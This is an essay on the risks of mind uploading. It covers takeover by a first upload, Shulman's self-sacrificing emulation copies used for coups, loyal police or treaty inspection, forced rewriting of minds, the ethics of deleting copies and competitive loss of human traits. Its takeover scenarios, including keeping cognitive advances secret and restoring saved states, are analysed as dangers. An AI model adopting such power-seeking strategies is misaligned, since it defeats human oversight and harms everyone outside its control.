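One of Bostrom's shrieks is a takeover by a "transcending upload", which sets off an intelligence explosion by running faster, adding processors or streamlining its architecture. If this happens suddenly, that upload becomes superhuman while everybody else stays at roughly human level, and it can then invent new technology and prevent anyone else from uploading. The future would reflect the wishes of one selfish person, which Bostrom considers "worse than worthless" in the worst case.

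A takeover by the first upload requires everybody else to do nothing to stop it. The upload will run on somebody's computer, and the owners can slow it down, pause it or restore an earlier version. A neuroscientist who doesn't know how to make his brain more intelligent won't know how to do it just because he has become a program. He could experiment on copies of himself, but each copy would have as good a claim to power as he does.

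But those colleagues might not compete with him. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Suppose Ruth's upload does her best work at ten o'clock on a good morning, and her employer saves her in that state. For each short job, he starts a copy from the saved state and deletes it afterward to make room for the next, so no copy gets tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold, but it works only if the copies cooperate.

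Some people would probably accept deletion. Anyone who shares Parfit's view of identity might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman also suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Even if such people are rare, their copies could soon be the majority, because when emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, those that accept deletion can outbid those that refuse.

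The same method can produce loyalty. A government could put copies of one saved state through exhaustive tests and staged situations, then use that state to staff its army, civil service and police. It could replace every officer with a fresh copy after a short shift, before her opinions had time to change. Shulman imagines one such officer for every other resident.

Copying an emulated soldier would remove an old obstacle to seizing power. If a coup needs a thousand soldiers, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the plot stays secret about once in 23,000 attempts. But a thousand copies of one soldier would not decide independently, so if the original would keep the secret, nearly all of the copies would too.

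A state run by such copies might also be more willing to start a war. Shulman imagines two powers that can each destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary citizens would see this as a 90% chance of death. A team of copies would lose little that it cared about, because it could restore its members from saved states. If the surviving industry could double the population every month, the population would recover in less than four months.

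In 2008, Hanson doubted that early copies would be this loyal, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. The comparison with twins is weak because twins have had years to grow apart, while these copies might have only an hour. When Hanson discussed the paper in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he treated it as an extra argument for the belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

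A better objection is that resetting the officers keeps them loyal by making them forget. A detective who starts every shift from the same saved state can read yesterday's notes but never becomes more experienced. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned something useful, but somebody would then have to test the new state's loyalty again. Copies also share their weaknesses, so an argument or a bribe that made one officer disloyal would probably work on the rest.

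Shulman also saw a benefit in copies. Two governments that distrust each other could send joint teams of them to inspect each other's territory. Any inspector could warn the world of a violation, but could otherwise send only short, public messages. Afterwards the inspectors would return to their saved states and forget any military secrets they had seen. Copies could therefore enforce a permanent tyranny or a treaty against dangerous technology.

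### Everyone at once, or nobody for a thousand years

To prevent a takeover, Den Otter wanted to upload many people at the same moment. Several superintelligent minds would then appear together, and he wrote in August 1999 that they would be more likely to compromise than fight. Anyone could join the project, and a security system would stop members from "ascending on the sly".

Yudkowsky asked den Otter whether he planned to upload six million people and then upgrade them all in step, and put the probability of that at zero. Den Otter answered that far fewer people would want to be in the first wave, and that AIs without consciousness might keep them synchronised for a time. But he conceded that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself".

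Yudkowsky was right, because a very small head start would be enough. Suppose the uploads run a million times faster than a brain and double their abilities every month of their own time. An upload who starts ten seconds early is nearly four months of upload time ahead of the others, and stays about fourteen times as capable. The project could prevent this by running everyone on one computer that gives each upload the same number of operations. But it could not distribute ideas equally, and an upload who discovered a better way to think would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

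The plan would also protect only the people who joined. Den Otter expected the rest to "die like the lemmings they are". Outsiders would have several new rulers to fear instead of one. Those rulers might restrain each other, but he gave no reason why they would care about outsiders.

A group with enough power could force everyone to advance at the same pace. In a scenario Yudkowsky called "The Pause", somebody develops advanced nanotechnology so far ahead of everyone else that they control the material world. They could then enhance all human brains slowly and together, or they could confiscate dangerous technology and declare a thousand-year holiday during which nobody ages or becomes superintelligent.

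Yudkowsky considered this only "very slightly plausible", because he doubted that nanotechnology would be easy enough to program for one group to get so far ahead. Staying in control would be difficult too. For the holiday to have a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years, the chance of a revolt, a leak or a change of heart among the rulers must average less than about 0.07% a year. A police force of identical copies might achieve that, but then nobody could remove the rulers if they became cruel.

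If the holiday ended on time, it might be one of the better outcomes. Bostrom considers whether a long delay before the posthuman era would be a disaster because nearly everyone now alive would die first, but that objection doesn't apply if nobody ages.

### Forced uploading and rewriting

Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a 1983 story that became a novel in 1985, is a fictional example of forced uploading. Vinge cited it in 1993 for depicting enormous changes that take only hours. A biologist turns some of his own white blood cells into tiny computers and injects himself with them. The cells become intelligent, rebuild his body and spread to other people. In the novel, they dissolve most of the population of North America but preserve people's minds in a society of cells. Almost nobody has a choice, although the cells mean no harm and someone who believes in pattern identity could say that hardly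 anyone dies.

Forcing destructive uploading on everyone would be mass killing if people don't survive it, however kind the intention. Even if they do survive, it would be a serious wrong, because it would impose one answer to a question on which thoughtful people disagree, and those who had answered differently could not go back.

In December 1998 Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that his allegiance was "to the Singularity first, humanity second", and that he would defer to superintelligent minds even if he knew it would lead to human extinction. Paul Hughes replied that his own allegiance was to himself first. He wanted greater intelligence too, but by transforming his ego rather than deleting it. In another message, Hughes asked whether Yudkowsky would let the Borg, the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs other species in pursuit of perfection, assimilate him if they arrived that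 day.

Hughes also argued that because both men were surer of their own awareness than of any theory about the singularity, they should protect their awareness first. Yudkowsky thought this confused certainty with desire. He was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but this didn't make him prefer the war. His logic was sound, but deferring to superintelligent minds made sense only if they would know what was right, a belief he later gave up. Without that belief, he would be submitting to whatever goals such a mind happened to have, and Hughes's wish to keep control of his own development looks like a sensible precaution.

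Rewriting a mind can be worse than uploading it by force, because it can also remove the victim's objection. A woman edited to love her captors will sincerely say she is grateful, so her approval is no evidence that the change was good for her. Her earlier self would be a better judge. If a backup from before the edit exists, a court could run it, show it what she has become, and ask whether it would have agreed to the change.

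Rewriting a mind precisely would require knowledge of the brain that nobody has, but trial and error could work on uploads. An owner who wanted obedient workers could make thousands of crude edits to copies of one person, delete the damaged copies and keep the most docile. Den Otter, who planned to test improvements on copies of himself, similarly suggested that the copies' free will might be "surgically removed".

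### What anyone owes a copy

Suppose Ruth's employer has ten thousand computers, and each runs one copy of her at a time, for an hour. He starts and deletes 240,000 copies a day. Deleting them may do little harm if each loses only an hour of memories, and every copy remembers agreeing to it. But Ruth agreed before she knew what the job would be. A copy that changes its mind after fifty minutes cannot leave, and no later copy will remember its complaint.

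It is also unclear how to count emulated minds. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines a computer that can run the happy life of a woman called Alice, with no effect on the outside world. He asks whether running it *N* times is worth *N* times as much as running it once, if the runs are identical down to the random numbers that determine chance events. If repeated lives were as valuable as different ones, there would be a practical reason to repeat Alice, because she would need only one scan and *N* different people would need *N*. Many people would think it a poor use of the universe to fill it with repeats of one life.

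The same doubt could become an excuse for cruelty, since somebody might claim that a thousand identical hours of misery were no worse than one. That argument would seldom apply to copies at work, because they receive different tasks, and random differences would soon make even those with the same task diverge, so each copy's misery would be a separate experience.

Giving every copy the full rights of a person creates the opposite problem. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds with far stronger claims to resources and influence than any human's, partly because mass-produced minds could benefit so much as a group. If copies could vote, power would go to whoever owned the most hardware. In a country with 50 million voters, a candidate who could afford 51 million loyal copies would win every election. Denying copies the vote might leave most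 of the country's minds with no political power. One vote for each original person would be a reasonable compromise at first, but it would become less fair as that person's copies spent years apart and came to want different things.

### Losing human traits one purchase at a time

Human minds could also disappear without anyone seizing power. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes a vast computer network where uploads and AIs earn their memory and processing time by selling what they produce. The uploads do badly because a human mind has to picture every program and account as something it can see or touch, while AIs deal with data directly. An upload also has to pay for a simulated body and surroundings. Moravec estimated that a brain would fit into 10¹⁵ bits and that the body and surroundings would take a thousand times more, so an upload who managed without them would cut her storage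 costs by 99.9%.

She can't just switch them off, because people who receive no signals from their senses begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. So she first replaces the parts of her mind that interpret sight and touch with simpler programs that have much the same effect on her consciousness. Her mind is still clumsier than the AIs', so she buys some of their programs and uses them to replace her inner ways of thinking, one by one. Moravec expected the result to think with wonderful clarity, but wrote that it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

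She agrees to every purchase, as she would with chosen enhancement, but she might refuse if she could afford to. The prospect doesn't seem to have troubled Moravec. He expected superhuman minds to occasionally think about the human past in such detail that the people in it would live again.

Bostrom thought the gradual loss of human minds could be a catastrophe. In an appendix to his 2002 paper, he outlined an argument that he developed in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Uploads can reproduce almost instantly and can change themselves without waiting for natural selection, so they could evolve very quickly. Anyone who spends resources on an unproductive activity, which Bostrom calls a "hobby", will grow more slowly than someone who reinvests everything. Play evolved in our ancestors because it was useful, but the useful activities of the future may not be ones we value, or even involve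 consciousness.

Suppose that Ruth spends a fraction *h* of her income on music, while a rival reinvests everything, and that growth is proportional to the share reinvested. If they start equally rich, then after the rival's wealth has doubled *n* times, Ruth's wealth as a fraction of his is

2^(−*hn*)

If Ruth spends a quarter of her income on music, she has about a thousandth of her rival's wealth by the time the rival's has doubled 40 times. She is still a billion times richer than when she started. Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. With perfect property rights, Ruth becomes relatively poor but can play the violin for as long as she likes, whereas without them, a rival with a thousand times her resources may be able to take everything she has.

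The argument also assumes that the traits we value are a handicap, but some may not be. *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of part of Bostrom's later book, raises the question of whether happiness helps people work harder. If it does, competition would favour happy uploads, at least until somebody found a cheaper way to motivate them. In *ems evolve* (2017), the Bayesian Investor blogger says he doesn't fear a "p-zombie apocalypse", a future full of beings that act like people but feel nothing, but he concedes that Bostrom's statement of the risk is so cautious that it is hard to disagree with.

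A world without conscious experience could come about in two ways. One is through competition, but only if experience is separable from useful work, so that somebody can save money by dropping it. Chalmers's arguments about exact duplicates don't rule this out, because an upload that has replaced half of its mind with AI programs no longer works like a human brain.

Human minds could also be lost if uploads never have experiences. Everyone might upload voluntarily, and waiting for signs of trouble would be useless because an upload's claims about having experiences wouldn't show whether it had them. It would be safer if many people remained biological, even after uploading appeared to succeed.

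Bostrom suggested protecting what we value from competition by taxing those without hobbies to support those who have them. A society that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concluded that the world might need a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. But a successful takeover would also produce a singleton. Shulman pointed out that teams of copies would make a singleton easier to form, which would reduce the danger from competition but increase the danger of rule by someone with terrible values.

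### Why anyone would want to be posthuman

*Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993) begins with a patient who has a very good reason to take these risks. A few decades from now, a doctor tells the patient that they have a rare disease medicine still can't cure and will die in six months. Uploading is worth it if it gives the patient more than a 0.05% chance of another thousand years, all as good as the six months they would give up. If they wait until their last week, they give up almost nothing. The main reason to hesitate is that they might wake up as somebody's property, in a life worse than death.

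Longer life is only part of the attraction. Bostrom observes that the desire for new capacities is as old as our species. In a 2008 essay, *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, he defined a posthuman as someone who greatly exceeds any present human in healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity. Most people would like to stay healthy for longer, understand more, or enjoy music more deeply. Bostrom saw no reason to think these things stop being valuable beyond the highest level humans have reached. He also thought a person could change this much and still be herself, as a child does when she grows up.

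The philosopher Nicholas Agar disagreed in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He accepts moderate enhancement but argues that radical enhancement would cut people off from experiences and relationships that are valuable to humans. For example, a musician might love a difficult sonata partly because she spent years learning it with friends who found it just as hard. If she became posthuman, she could learn it in a second, and her friends' playing might interest her no more than a toddler's. She might enjoy far better music, but Agar denies that what posthumans value gives humans a reason to become posthuman.

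Bostrom's comparison with childhood is a fairly good reply. A seven-year-old may see no appeal in string quartets, but she would miss something if she never grew up. Agar can answer that growing up is part of human life, while becoming posthuman means leaving it. Agar's argument gives Ruth a reason to hesitate before leaving her friends behind, and it is a strong argument against upgrading anyone by force. It is a much weaker reason to stop her if she understands the loss and still wants to upgrade.

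Agar has another argument, which he calls Searle's wager. If Searle is right that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, uploading is fatal. If Searle is wrong, an upload may still gain too little over somebody with the best biological enhancements to justify the risk. Let *p* be the probability that uploading is fatal, and let *U* be the value of a successful upload's life divided by the value of the best biological alternative. Uploading is the better bet only if

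(1 − *p*)*U* > 1

*U* has to be more than 1.11 when *p* is 10%, and more than 2 when *p* is 50%. Someone whose doctors could keep her young for centuries might reasonably decline to upload. For a patient with six months to live, staying biological is worth so little that the same reasoning strongly favours uploading.

### Choosing the first upload

The dangers would be smaller if the first upload were someone trustworthy. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have". They would consider only volunteers aged 21 to 65, and would exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Their ideal candidate is a competent researcher who has been happy for a long time, avoids conflict, cares about everyone's welfare and has little interest in power. They advise against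 choosing the person by popular election.

Candidates would also go through a long training period, like NASA's early astronauts, so that the organisers could get to know them and the candidates could change their minds before the upload. Feygin and colleagues worry that a volunteer might regret being uploaded but be unable to undo it, because ethical rules could forbid anyone to switch off the emulation. The organisers also cannot tell volunteers everything that people might one day do with the results, so consent could never be fully informed.

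The listed virtues are sensible, but psychologists measure them in people with ordinary amounts of power. A candidate may have been gentle all her life because other people could have stopped her if she wasn't. In 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter that he would rather trust an AI than an upload, even an upload of himself. Shulman's testing method would help, because the project could give copies of the candidate a thousand chances to seize power, starting each from the same saved state so that none would remember the earlier trials. But a decent candidate might object to using copies this way.

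The people keenest to be uploaded may also be the wrong ones to upload. Early destructive scans will attract volunteers who take risks lightly, and the people most willing to improve themselves by trial and error will be those who don't mind creating damaged copies. A careful project would have to turn many of them away, but a hurried one might accept them.

Limits on copying would help against several of these dangers, because no ruler could create an army of himself and wages would fall more slowly. But a country that imposed limits on its own would soon be far weaker than a rival whose economy doubled every month. So the limits would have to be international, with inspectors who could examine any large computer. Such computers are hard to hide because they need a lot of chips and electricity, but more efficient emulations would need less of both and be easier to hide.

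These rules would also have to work once other kinds of mind exist. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that emulation is not a stable end state, though it might help people build safe AI. The first uploads might then have little time to decide what to build next. Bostrom warned that an evolutionary race could be difficult or impossible to stop once it began, so governments would need to agree on limits before anyone started copying uploads for profit.
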